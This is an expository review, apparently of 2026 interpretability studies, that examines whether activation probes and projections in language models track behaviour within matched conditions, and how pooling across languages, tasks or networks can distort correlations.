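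They also checked whether any one source of tasks determined the direction, by removing each of the five in turn and repeating the analysis. Removing BailBench, the main source of harmful requests, produced a direction whose cosine similarity with the original was 0.959. Removing Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, changed the direction most, lowering the similarity to 0.705. The contrast between harmful and harmless tasks therefore did not determine the direction on its own.

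### Predicting preferences from the text alone

Gilg and colleagues compared their probe with one trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. The encoder has no access to Gemma's activations, so the second probe's accuracy shows how well a task's content alone predicts Gemma's preferences. The probe trained on Gemma's activations predicted those preferences better. The same was true for Qwen, and the advantage was larger when the researchers left whole topics out of the training data.

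This baseline is more demanding than a list of topics, because the encoder can also represent differences between two tasks on the same topic. The advantage suggests that the models' activations contain information about preferences that is hard to obtain from the text, but it could also mean that the activations represent the text in more useful detail than the encoder does. Because the researchers trained the second probe to predict the same utilities, they acknowledge that it may itself have learned features related to how desirable a task is. In some of their tests of harmful and harmless requests, the second probe outperformed Gemma's own probe.

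### The same task under different instructions

The best way to rule out the kind of task as an explanation is to keep the task the same and change the model's preference for it. Gilg and colleagues did this by adding instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", then measuring how the probe's prediction and the model's choices changed for tasks about cheese. Across eight topics, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

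Differences between tasks cannot produce this correlation, because the researchers compared each task with itself. The direction evidently follows changes in preference that depend on the context. But the correlation pools instructions to like something with instructions to dislike it, which have opposite effects. Two equal groups 8.7 within-group standard deviations apart on both measures would give a correlation of 0.95 even with no relation inside either group. The result does not show whether, among the instructions to like something, a larger change in the projection goes with a larger change in choices.

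A more detailed experiment changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, so that the model's character was either fascinated by a subject or bored by it. Gemma's probe ranked the task most affected by this change first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons, and Qwen's did so in 26 of 28. Across all tasks and comparisons, the change in the projection correlated with the change in behaviour at 0.62 in Gemma and 0.63 in Qwen. This is good evidence that the probes respond to specific preferences and not just to broad topics.

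Another test is to instruct the model to play an evil character. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and gave the model a response that complied. Gemma's probe normally rated the harmful version 4.52 points lower on average, but rated it 1.15 points higher when the model played the evil character. A probe that only recognised harmful content would not have reversed. The text-encoder probe's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers measured the projection after the response. In Qwen, and in both models before the response, the difference shrank towards zero without changing sign.

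The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the normal assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That is much lower than 0.867, so the probe captures only part of what determines preferences when the model plays a very different character.

Steering also worked for tasks of the same kind. The researchers added the direction to one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other. Over the range of strengths they tested, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. The effect was similar whether the pair contained two harmless tasks, two harmful ones or one of each, so the direction does more than move tasks between "harmful" and "harmless". A random direction of the same size had no effect.

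In Qwen, steering with the same method changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though Qwen's probe predicted utilities better, with a correlation of 0.946 at the layer tested. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and the researchers note that steering a single direction tends to be less effective in models with its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Even in Gemma, completely removing the direction left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged.

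## Does a stronger internal signal go with more of the behaviour inside one condition?

Gilg and colleagues compared each task with itself, and three other studies from 2026 made similarly close comparisons. One compared two versions of the same financial scenario and found little or no relation between the model's internal state and what it did next. Another compared turns of the same conversation, and the revised version of that study also found little or no relation. The third compared conversations that differ only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, and found strong relations for some groups of users and none for others.

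### Paper and realized gains

In 2016, the economist Alex Imas found that people took more risk after a *paper* loss, which could still be won back, and less after a *realized* loss, once the money had changed hands. This is called the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett tested whether 25 language models show it too. The wording of the scenario clearly affected the models' answers, but not in the human pattern. For example, models bet more after larger realized losses, whereas people bet less.

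They then built a direction in the internal representations of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 756 pairs of prompts about investments, salaries, reimbursements, casino games and other matters. Each pair presented the same kind of outcome, still open in one prompt and closed, or "realized", in the other. On another 756 pairs, the realized prompt had the higher projection onto this direction 91.1% of the time.

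To relate the projection to behaviour, they used 324 further pairs of prompts about casinos or investments, in which the model had to name a wager in Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The direction separated the prompts in these pairs less well, with an average gap of 137 compared with 413 in the previous set. The realized prompt had the higher projection in 80.6% of pairs.

Across individual prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84.44 francs higher (p < 0.00001). Walsh and Barkett then controlled for whether the outcome was paper or realized, whether it was a gain or a loss, how large the amount was, whether the topic was a casino or an investment, and which of several language models had written the prompt. The difference fell to 5.21 francs (p = 0.776). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −31 to 41 francs, so even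 the upper end is only about half the original estimate.

Most of the original relation therefore came from differences between kinds of prompt. For example, prompts about large sums might both have higher projections and lead to larger bets. Walsh and Barkett don't report which of the five features mattered most.

For risk, by contrast, a projection one standard deviation higher went with a risk level 0.136 points higher before the controls and 0.134 points higher after them, although the p-value rose from 0.021 to 0.053. Without further analysis, these results would have suggested a weak graded relation.

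### Why matched pairs are a harder test

Controlling for a feature such as topic or amount only sorts the prompts into broad groups. Two casino scenarios in the same group may still differ in many unrecorded ways, such as how the question is phrased. A matched pair removes many of these differences because its two prompts share a scenario.

Suppose the wager in pair $k$ depends on the scenario, the wording and the projection $p$:

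$$y_k^{\text{paper}}=a_k+\beta\,p_k^{\text{paper}}+\text{noise},\qquad y_k^{\text{real}}=a_k+\delta+\beta\,p_k^{\text{real}}+\text{noise}$$

Here $a_k$ is the effect of everything the two prompts share, $\delta$ is the average effect of changing the wording from paper to realized, and $\beta$ is the number of extra francs for each unit of projection. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

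$$\Delta y_k=\delta+\beta\,\Delta p_k+\text{noise}$$

The scenario's effect, $a_k$, has cancelled out. Pearson's formula then subtracts the average change from the change in each pair, which removes $\delta$ too and leaves $\beta$, the graded relation. The correlation between the changes can be high only if the pairs with the largest change in projection also tend to have the largest change in wager. The direction was built to separate paper prompts from realized ones, but that separation alone does not raise this correlation.

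Four invented pairs show how much difference this can make:

| Pair | Paper prompt: projection, wager | Realized prompt: projection, wager | Change in projection | Change in wager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small sum) | 1, 100 | 2, 120 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 (small sum) | 2, 120 | 5, 100 | 3 | −20 |
| 3 (large sum) | 6, 500 | 7, 480 | 1 | −20 |
| 4 (large sum) | 7, 480 | 10, 500 | 3 | 20 |

Across the eight prompts, projection and wager have a correlation of 0.86, because both are higher in scenarios with large sums. The changes in projection and wager within pairs have a correlation of 0.

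A matched pair is in effect a condition with only two cases. Each change between them contains the noise of two answers. But if the two prompts vary independently around the averages for their scenario, subtraction doubles the variance of the projection as well as the variance of the noise, so the correlation between the changes is the same as the correlation within scenarios.

In Walsh and Barkett's data, changes in projection correlated at 0.072 with changes in wager and at 0.001 with changes in risk level. The apparent relation with risk, which had survived the controls, disappeared. It could have come from unrecorded differences between scenarios or from chance.

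If all 324 pairs gave usable answers, the 95% confidence interval for the wager correlation runs from −0.04 to 0.18. The real interval is probably a little wider, because the model sometimes failed to reply with two numbers as instructed. The projection could still be weakly related to how wagers changed, but it would explain only a few per cent of the variance.

Judging by the published figures, the change in projection seems to have varied widely between pairs, so range restriction probably doesn't explain such a low correlation. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, an average of 137 with 80.6% above zero implies a standard deviation of about 159, which is larger than the average. Some of that variation may be noise, however, which would weaken any correlation.

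Matched pairs can also remove part of a real relation. If the model represents some scenarios as more final than others, and bets more in them for that reason, both prompts in a pair share the effect and the subtraction cancels it. The low correlation is evidence against a graded relation for the change from "paper" to "realized" wording, which is the change the direction is supposed to represent.

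Steering also did not show an effect. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at the last token of each prompt, at five strengths from −50 to 150. Steering by 50 towards "realized" raised the average wager by 7.24 francs, and steering by 50 towards "paper" raised it by 11.80. If the direction controlled the wager, the two changes should have had opposite signs. The median change was 0 at every strength.

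Other studies steered with pushes far larger than natural differences between prompts. Here, the strongest push was about as large as the average gap between the two prompts in a pair, if the steering strengths and the projections use the same scale. But the test covered only one layer and one token position, so steering differently might have worked.

Gemma may make little use of the distinction between paper and realized scenarios. When Walsh and Barkett had it label each scenario as one or the other, it was right 52% of the time, because it favoured "paper" for nearly everything. They treat this result as provisional because some prompts contained the instruction twice. If it holds, the activations differ between the two kinds of prompt, but the model's answers barely depend on that difference. A larger model might behave differently.

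### Two versions of a study of self-ratings

Matched prompts are not available for every behaviour. Researchers can instead compare turns within the same conversation, treating each conversation as a condition. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used conversations to test whether a model's ratings of its own state follow the corresponding projections. They later revised the paper as *Don't Ask*, and the two versions reached nearly opposite conclusions.

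Both used the same basic procedure. Another language model played the user in ten-turn conversations. At each turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was right now, from 0 to 9. The question never became part of the original conversation, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. Models tend to repeat one or two digits when they answer such questions, so the researchers averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They compared this rating with the projection during the model's previous response, before it had seen the question.

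The main model in the earlier version was LLaMA 3.2 3B, with 40 conversations. The Spearman correlations between rating and projection ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across four pairs of opposite states: happy and sad, interested and bored, focused and distracted, and impulsive and planning. A rising curve fitted to the projection explained 12% to 54% of the variance in the ratings, and about 93% in the best case for a larger LLaMA model. Martorell and Bianchi concluded that self-ratings were a viable way to track such states.

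In the revision, the average association between the rating and the projection before the question ranged from 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the state. These values are the expected change in the rating, in standard deviations, when the projection rises by one standard deviation. The 2% of variance mentioned earlier is inflated because it averages only the 13 combinations of model and state with a positive and significant association. The average over all 32 combinations was 1.0%.

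Several things changed between the versions:

| | Earlier version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA 3.2 3B, with four others to test whether the results generalise | Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits |
| Conversations per model | 40, on everyday topics | 100, of which 40 had topics written to elicit one of the states |
| Projection | Average over five neighbouring layers | One layer, with each coordinate of the direction divided by its variance |
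| Statistic | Spearman's correlation | Slope from a mixed model, adjusted for turn |
| Result | 0.40 to 0.76 | 0.02 to 0.11 on average |

A mixed model here is a regression that gives each conversation its own average rating and its own trend over the turns. The revision's results don't support attributing the whole fall to the change of statistic. That explanation assumes the earlier correlations came from differences between conversations or between early and late turns.

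The wider choice of models isn't the main reason either. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the main model of the earlier version, the revised associations were 0.06 for happiness, 0.02 for interest, 0.01 for focus and 0.02 for impulsivity, and none was significant. The new topics are also an unlikely cause, because topics that elicit strong states should widen the range of projections, which tends to raise a correlation.

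Removing the adjustment for turn does not bring the high correlations back either. Without it, 7 of the 32 associations were significantly positive and 11 were significantly negative. The new way of calculating the projection remains a plausible cause, but Martorell and Bianchi needed its division by the variance mainly for the Gemma models, whose activations vary enormously in one coordinate, and not for LLaMA. The cause of the fall is not established. Applying the old projection to the new conversations, and the new projection to the old ones, would show how much the new calculation contributed.

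### Ratings and projections that drift apart

The negative associations come from trends over the conversation. Averaged over the eight models, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose between the first and the tenth turn, while the corresponding projections fell:

| State | Change in rating (points) | Change in projection (standard deviations) | Association before the question | Association after the question |
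|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.70 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.46 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The turn number therefore acts like a condition, and it can reverse the sign of a relation, as in Simpson's paradox. For happiness in LLaMA 8B and Gemma 4B, the association was positive after adjusting for turn (0.07 and 0.18) but significantly negative without the adjustment. If the signal and the behaviour had both risen over the turns, failing to adjust for turn would have produced a positive correlation instead.

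Much of the trend also comes from the first turn. The happiness projection fell by 0.63 standard deviations from the first turn to the tenth, but by only 0.17 from the second to the tenth. For focus, the fall after the first turn wasn't significant. The first turn differs from all the others, so a correlation over ten turns depends heavily on whether the study includes it.

Martorell and Bianchi also compared different conversations at the same turn. This comparison excludes any trend over turns but keeps the differences between conversations. The average correlation was 0.13 at the first turn and 0.08 or 0.09 later. The relation was weak between conversations as well as within them, even though the researchers had chosen 40 of the topics to make the conversations differ.

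### A stronger relation after the question

The rating is more closely associated with the projection after the model has processed the question. At the token where the answer begins, the projection explained 8.4% of the variance in the ratings over all 32 combinations, compared with 1.0% before the question. The association reached 0.88 for interest in LLaMA 8B.

This relation does hold within a condition, but it isn't evidence that the rating reflects the model's state during the conversation. The question shifts the projection, even when it is about something else, such as the length of the previous response. It also shrinks the differences between turns. In the median combination, the standard deviation of the projection after the question was a fifth of its usual size. Because the model chooses its rating at this token, the projection there may partly represent the number the model is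 about to give.

A steering experiment on LLaMA 3.2 3B tested the periods before and after the start of the question separately. When the researchers steered only the response before the question, the projection over that response moved by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation, but the rating changed by at most 0.05 points. When they steered from the question onwards, the rating changed by between 0.47 and 1.86 points. Steering the whole conversation before the question changed the rating noticeably only for focus, by 0.81 points. The direction therefore affects the rating, but mostly through the projection while the model is reading and answering the question.

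Even after the question, the rating is not specific to the state being rated. Martorell and Bianchi compared the rating's associations with all four projections in each of the 32 combinations. The matching projection had the strongest association in 9 combinations, compared with 8 expected by chance. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness projection and 0.03 with the focus projection. This lack of specificity would not show up if each rating were compared with only one projection.

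### Film recommendations after hints about the user

Correlations within a single condition can also be strong. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how models change their recommendations when a user hints at a demographic identity, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on nine conditions: Black, Asian and White users, male and female users, and children, adolescents, adults and older adults.

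Each condition had 50 pairs of five-turn conversations. The two conversations in a pair covered the same topics, but only one contained the hints. Both ended with the same request for five films, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so random sampling added no noise to the recommendations.

The internal measurement was not a projection. For each pair, Yan and colleagues took the difference between the two activations at the last token of the request and calculated its length:

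$$s=\frac{\lVert A(\text{with hints})-A(\text{neutral})\rVert}{\lVert A(\text{request alone})\rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of the activation for the request alone makes layers comparable. They averaged the result over the layers that carried most of the hints' effect on the output, identified separately for each condition. A larger value means the hints changed the activations more, in any direction.

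They scored behaviour in two ways. The first used a text-embedding model to measure how much the plots of the five recommended films differed in meaning between the two conversations. The second was the increase in the share of the five films that a judge, GPT-4o, associated with the hinted identity. A human who labelled a sample of the films agreed with the judge 80% of the time.

Every correlation in the study covers the 50 pairs from one model and one condition. The fact that hints about Black users change recommendations far more than hints about White users therefore can't contribute. Both measurements are also differences within a matched pair, so features that the two conversations share have less influence too. The results for three of the conditions were:

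| Hinted identity | Models with a significant change in recommendations | Correlation with difference in plots | Correlation with share of identity-related films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5 of 5 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Child | 5 of 5 | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| White | 0 of 5 | 0.34 at most | 0.18 in the one model with enough variation |

The highest correlation was 0.87, for hints about Asian users in Llama 3 8B. With 50 pairs, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.78 to 0.92. The correlations for Black users and children are also much stronger than the within-pair correlations for wagers and than the revised associations between self-ratings and the projection before the question.

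Across all 45 combinations of model and condition, correlations tended to be stronger where the average change in the recommendations was larger (Spearman's correlation was 0.54). Yan and colleagues take this to mean that the internal measurement tracks the behaviour when the behaviour changes. But a lack of variation in the recommendations would produce the same pattern, as with the judge's scores in the study by Heidari and colleagues, so the weak results for White users don't show that the relation is absent for them.

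Hints about adults are more informative because, on average, they significantly changed the recommendations of two models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4. But within this condition, the pairs with larger changes in activation didn't tend to have larger changes in recommendations. The internal measurement's correlations with the two behaviour scores were 0.04 and 0.06 in Qwen and −0.02 for both in Phi-4.

### What could still produce a within-condition correlation

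A few extreme cases can still influence a correlation when all the cases come from one condition. Yan and colleagues calculated a correlation with the share of identity-related films whenever that share changed in at least three of the 50 pairs. Suppose it changed by the same amount in exactly three pairs and not at all in the other 47. The correlation would reach 0.5 if the internal measurement were, on average, about 2.1 standard deviations higher in those three pairs than in the rest.

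Llama's results for adolescents might be an example of this. The internal measurement correlated at 0.58 with the share of films associated with adolescents but at only 0.19 with the overall difference in plots. A plot of the 50 points, or the number of pairs in which the share changed, would show whether it is. This explanation is less likely for Black users and children, because both behaviour scores correlated clearly with the internal measurement in every model.

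The 50 pairs in a condition could also form two groups. The researchers drew the hints at random from a pool, so they were probably more obvious in some conversations than in others. If a model switches to a different kind of film once the hints are obvious enough, the correlation could come mostly from the difference between pairs above and below that point. Sorting the pairs by which hints they contained would test this.

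It is also unclear what the internal measurement represents. The length of the difference increases with any change between the two conversations, including changes unrelated to identity. A user who talks about an unusual hobby may get unusual recommendations for that reason alone. The correlations with identity-related films are better evidence here than those with the difference in plots, because a general change in the conversation would not necessarily lead to more films associated with the hinted group.

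Yan and colleagues also tested whether the activations affect the recommendations. In three of the models, they averaged the activation differences for a condition to get a direction, then removed the activations' component along that direction while the model wrote its answer. This often reduced the hints' influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics did, and it largely preserved the models' scores on general benchmarks. When a conversation hinted at two identities, however, they could remove the influence of one without affecting the other only for some models and identities.

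In conversations with two kinds of hint, the activation difference was close to a weighted sum of the differences for each kind alone, but the change in recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate changes. This shortfall is compatible with a straight-line relation between the length of the activation difference and the change in behaviour, although Yan and colleagues see it as a mismatch between the internal signal and the output. The length of a sum of two vectors is usually less than the sum of their lengths. If the two differences were equally long and at right angles, and simply added together, the combined difference would be √2 times as long as each, which is 29% less than twice as long. Behaviour that rose in proportion to the length would then fall short by 29% too.

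A company could not calculate this measurement for a real conversation because it requires a neutral version of the same conversation. Projecting the conversation onto the averaged direction would not require a neutral version, but the correlations of up to 0.87 used the length of each pair's own difference and may not hold for the projection. Testing this would require projecting only the conversations with hints onto a direction built from other pairs, then recalculating the correlation within each condition.

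## What happens when languages, tasks or models are pooled?

Yan and colleagues calculated each correlation within one model and one group of users. Many studies instead pool cases from several languages, tasks or models, because more cases give a more precise estimate and the result seems more general. But differences between those languages, tasks or models then affect the correlation too.

### Fifteen African languages

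In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) asked whether a model's activations reveal which inputs are worth passing to a larger model. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The test set had 9,000 examples, 600 in each of 15 African languages. Ogunade measured the benefit of the larger model as the probability it gave the correct answer minus the probability the smaller model gave it. The average benefit was 0.099.

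Three measures describe how the token activations for one example are arranged at one layer. *Angular dispersion* measures how much they differ in direction:

$$D=1-\left\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{x_t}{\lVert x_t\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. $D$ is 0 if all the activations point the same way and 1 if their directions cancel out completely.

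*Effective rank* measures how many dimensions the activations vary in. After subtracting the average activation, we can divide the remaining variation among perpendicular directions, with shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that add up to 1. Then

$$R=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

If five directions have equal shares, $R$ is 5. If two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is only 1.38, because the second adds little. The third measure, *spectral concentration*, is the largest share.

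Ogunade calculated these measures at three layers of three multilingual models. On average across the layers, differences between languages accounted for 48% to 58% of the variance in angular dispersion, depending on the model, but only 8% to 15% of the variance in effective rank. The share for spectral concentration was in between for every model.

Ogunade then calculated Spearman correlations between each measure and the benefit of the larger model, adjusting for the smaller model's confidence, the number of tokens and how finely the tokenizer had split the words. For three of the measures from mDeBERTa, which was also the larger model, the results were:

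| Measure | η² | Pooled correlation | Within-language correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 0.757 | 0.296 | 0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 0.040 | −0.009 | −0.127 |
| Spectral concentration, layer 12 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.099 |

A researcher who selected measures by their pooled correlation would keep angular dispersion and discard effective rank, even though effective rank has the stronger relation within languages.

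The formula for splitting a correlation explains the result for angular dispersion. Languages also account for 12.6% of the variance in the benefit, so the correlation between language averages has a weight of √(0.757 × 0.126), or 0.31. The within-language correlation has a weight of 0.46 and contributes only 0.03 to the pooled correlation. The remaining 0.27 must come from differences between languages, so the language averages must correlate at about 0.87. This is approximate, because Ogunade's correlations use ranks and adjust for other variables.

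The same calculation does not reproduce the pooled correlation reported for effective rank, −0.009. The within-language relation should contribute −0.12 and differences between languages at most 0.07, so the pooled correlation should be no higher than −0.05. The adjustments could plausibly explain the gap, because effective rank depends partly on the number of tokens, and a single adjustment for all 15 languages can give a different result from a separate adjustment in each.

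Even the correlation of −0.127 explains only 1.6% of the variance, although with 9,000 examples its p-value is below 10⁻³¹. The correlation also depends on how we define the benefit. Ogunade tried a second definition, which was 1 if the larger model corrected a wrong answer, −1 if it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The within-language correlation between effective rank and this benefit was only −0.027, which was not significant. The smaller model's confidence showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.003 for the first definition and −0.099 for the second.

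None of the measures was useful for deciding when to use the larger model. In the 11 languages where the smaller model did better than chance, the best method tested was 54.5% accurate when it sent 60% of examples to the larger model. Sending every example there gave 57.7%. Calculating effective rank at mDeBERTa's last layer also requires running mDeBERTa, so this measure could not save computation by itself.

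### A failed prediction about η²

After studying two models, Ogunade hypothesised that η² predicts how misleading a pooled correlation is. If so, measures with a higher η² would have a larger gap between the absolute values of the pooled and within-language correlations. Ogunade added a third model, XLM-R-base, to test this. Each model provided nine measures (three kinds at three layers).

Across all 27 measures, η² and the gap had a Spearman correlation of 0.415. A permutation test, which shuffles the values to see how often chance gives a result this strong, gave p = 0.032, but the 95% bootstrap confidence interval ran from −0.031 to 0.737. Within individual models, the correlation was 0.917 for mDeBERTa and 0.133 for each of the other two. The apparent relationship therefore came almost entirely from mDeBERTa, and results from the model added to test it did not confirm it. The permutation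 test also treated the 27 measures as independent, although measures from the same model share layers and examples.

With only nine measures, the 95% confidence interval for the third model's correlation of 0.133 runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result cannot rule out a relation. But the formula for splitting a correlation gives a reason not to expect the relation to hold in general. A high η² for the measure makes a large error possible but does not guarantee one, because the contribution of language differences also depends on the between-language share for the benefit and on the correlation between the language averages. If the language averages for angular dispersion had been unrelated to the average benefit, pooling would have lowered its correlation from 0.06 to 0.03 instead of raising it to 0.30.

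Languages account for only 12.6% of the variance in the benefit, so differences between languages can contribute at most √0.126, or 0.35, to any pooled correlation between a measure and the benefit, however high the measure's η² is.

Pooling languages can also make a result look more certain than it is. mDeBERTa had an accuracy of 54.5% across the 15 languages, compared with 52.3% for XLM-R-large, a model twice its size. When Ogunade resampled examples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points, so mDeBERTa seemed clearly better. Resampling whole languages first, and then examples within them, gave an interval of −3.5 to 8.3 points. The second interval is the right one for a claim about languages in general, because the difference varied widely between them, with mDeBERTa 22 points better in Igbo and 14.5 points worse in Amharic.

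### Facts recalled in ten languages

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong, without testing it on those combinations. They hypothesised that if two concepts have similar directions, the model has trouble keeping them apart when it needs both. They call this overlap *interference*. For two directions, their interference score is half the absolute value of the cosine between them.

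One experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B's recall of facts, such as the capital of Spain, in ten languages. The researchers represented each fact by its activation in English, and each language by a set of perpendicular directions that captured 99% of the variation in activations from ordinary text. Apart from a small correction, a fact's interference score was the average absolute cosine between its activation and those directions.

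Within each of the ten languages, the model was less likely to recall facts with more interference. The correlation between interference and a correct answer ranged from −0.288 in Dutch to −0.081 in Chinese. All ten correlations were significant but weak, and the strongest explained only 8% of the variance.

When Lu, Zhang and colleagues pooled the languages, they found only a weakly negative relation, which they plot without giving a number. They attribute this to the model being better at some languages than others. It failed 22% of the time in Dutch and 71% in Korean, for reasons that may have little to do with interference. The interference scores may not be comparable between languages either. Capturing 99% of the variation may take more directions in some languages than in others, and averaging over more directions tends to lower the score.

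The pooled analysis used averages for 20 topics in each language, such as national capitals, instead of individual facts. The relation within languages was also less consistent for these averages. On held-out facts, the topic-level Spearman correlations range from −0.68 in Ukrainian to 0.11 in Vietnamese, with an average of −0.32, and only five of the ten are significant. The study therefore shows that interference is related to errors within each language, but it does not report how much pooling would weaken that relation among individual facts.

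### A sign change in two-step questions

The same study contains a clearer reversal. The researchers gave models questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those for which the model could answer both parts separately. They expected that models tended to answer fewer questions correctly when the two parts interfered more. With the original activations, the correlation for Llama 3.2 3B was 0.178, opposite to the direction they expected.

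The activations formed clusters that reflected features such as the type of prompt. The range of interference and the average accuracy both varied with the pair of clusters that a question's parts came from. Among questions with the same pair, accuracy tended to be lower when interference was higher, but differences between pairs hid this pattern when all the questions were pooled, an example of Simpson's paradox. When Lu, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average activation before calculating the cosines, the correlation became −0.210.

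This correction changes the interference scores but not accuracy, so the groups still differ in average accuracy. Unlike a within-condition correlation, the correlation of −0.210 pools all the groups, and some of it could come from differences between them. The plots for separate groups are better evidence because they show the expected trend within each group.

The researchers chose the clusters for Llama by looking at plots of the activations. For two other models, they used an automatic clustering method and found correlations of −0.146 and −0.207, which makes it less likely that the result depended on choosing the clusters by hand.

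Averaging over questions makes the relation between interference and accuracy look much stronger. Interference explains only about 4% of the variance in whether the model answers a particular question correctly. But when the researchers grouped the questions into bins by interference, the correlation between interference and the bins' average accuracy was above 0.85 in absolute value.

Another experiment tested how much interference scores depend on the individual model. It compared 75 small networks that differed only in their random seed, all trained on the same data from an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". For each network, the researchers ranked the commands by its own interference scores and by those of each of the other 74, then checked how well each ranking predicted its errors. Counting up from the worst predictor, a network's own ranking came 42nd on average,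 compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference was significant (p = 0.008), which suggests that the scores contain some information specific to each network. But another network's scores often predicted its errors as well or better, so much of the correlation probably reflects which commands are hard for all the networks.

### Function vectors for three tasks and for twelve

A *function vector* is a direction for steering a model to perform a task. The function vector for antonyms is the average difference between activations for prompts with examples, such as "hot, cold", and prompts without them. Steering with it can make the model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples.

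The same task can have many wordings, such as "The opposite of hot is" or "antonym(hot) =". An early study of three tasks in one model built vectors from different wordings and found a pooled correlation of −0.572 between the cosine of two vectors and the accuracy of the first vector on the second wording. More similar vectors therefore went with lower accuracy, the opposite of what one might expect. The correlation disappeared within tasks. For two of the three tasks, the vectors barely worked even on the wording used to build them, so the pooled correlation mostly reflected the difference between those two tasks and the one where the vectors worked.

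Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, repeated the analysis with 12 tasks, eight wordings per task and six models. The pooled correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 across models. The task alone accounted for 40% to 58% of the variance in accuracy, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average correlation within tasks was 0.007. Nadaf concludes that the earlier negative correlation was an artefact of having so few tasks.

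A smaller reversal remained in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, where the pooled correlation was negative but the average correlation within tasks was 0.139. Nadaf explains that easy tasks had similar vectors and high accuracy, while hard tasks had vectors of varying similarity and low accuracy. But that pattern would raise the pooled correlation. Differences between tasks could make it negative only if tasks with lower accuracy had more similar vectors on average. A plot of the 12 task averages would show whether they did.

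The reported p-values may also be too small. For the base version of Mistral, Nadaf reports a correlation of −0.199 with a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶. Each model has 672 ordered pairs of wordings (56 for each task), and with that many data points the p-value would be about 10⁻⁷. The reported value implies nearly 10,800 data points, or 16 for each pair, which suggests that the calculation counted each pair at 16 layers as if the layers were independent. Even the 672 pairs are not independent, because swapping the two wordings leaves the cosine unchanged.

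A vector's performance on its own wording was a much better predictor of its performance on other wordings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. These correlations may also reflect large differences between tasks, since a vector for an easy task tends to work on any wording. Calculating them within each task would show whether a vector's performance on its own wording helps in choosing between two wordings of the same task.

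### When each point is a trained network

Researchers who study *generalization*, meaning how well a network performs on new data, often train many networks and correlate some property of each with its test accuracy. Each point in the correlation is a whole network, and the conditions are the choices made in building and training it, such as the number of layers.

A 2020 contest asked for measures that predict generalization and released about 150 image-recognition networks. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed two measures that need only a network's weights. The first, the log spectral norm, reflects the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. The second, alpha, describes how quickly the weight matrices' eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. If the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls roughly in proportion to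 λ^−α, a smaller alpha means more of them are large. Different theories predict that better networks have smaller norms and smaller alphas.

Networks in the same group had the same number of layers but differed in training settings such as batch size. The table below shows the trends within groups for the second of the contest's two sets, which contained 54 networks. It uses Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

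| Group | Test accuracy and log spectral norm | Test accuracy and alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, three batch sizes | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 |
| Trend when pooled | falls | rises |

Within groups, better networks had smaller alphas, as predicted, but tended to have larger norms, contrary to the prediction. Both trends reversed in the pooled data, so someone who looked only at those data would have accepted the theory about norms and rejected the one about alpha.

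Martin and Mahoney point out that the pooled and within-group trends can both be right, because they describe different comparisons. A researcher adjusting the training settings of a ten-layer network needs the trend within groups, while one choosing the number of layers needs the trend between them. But the pooled reversal is based on only four groups and three different depths, which is little evidence about depth in general. Neither measure reversed in the contest's other set of networks.

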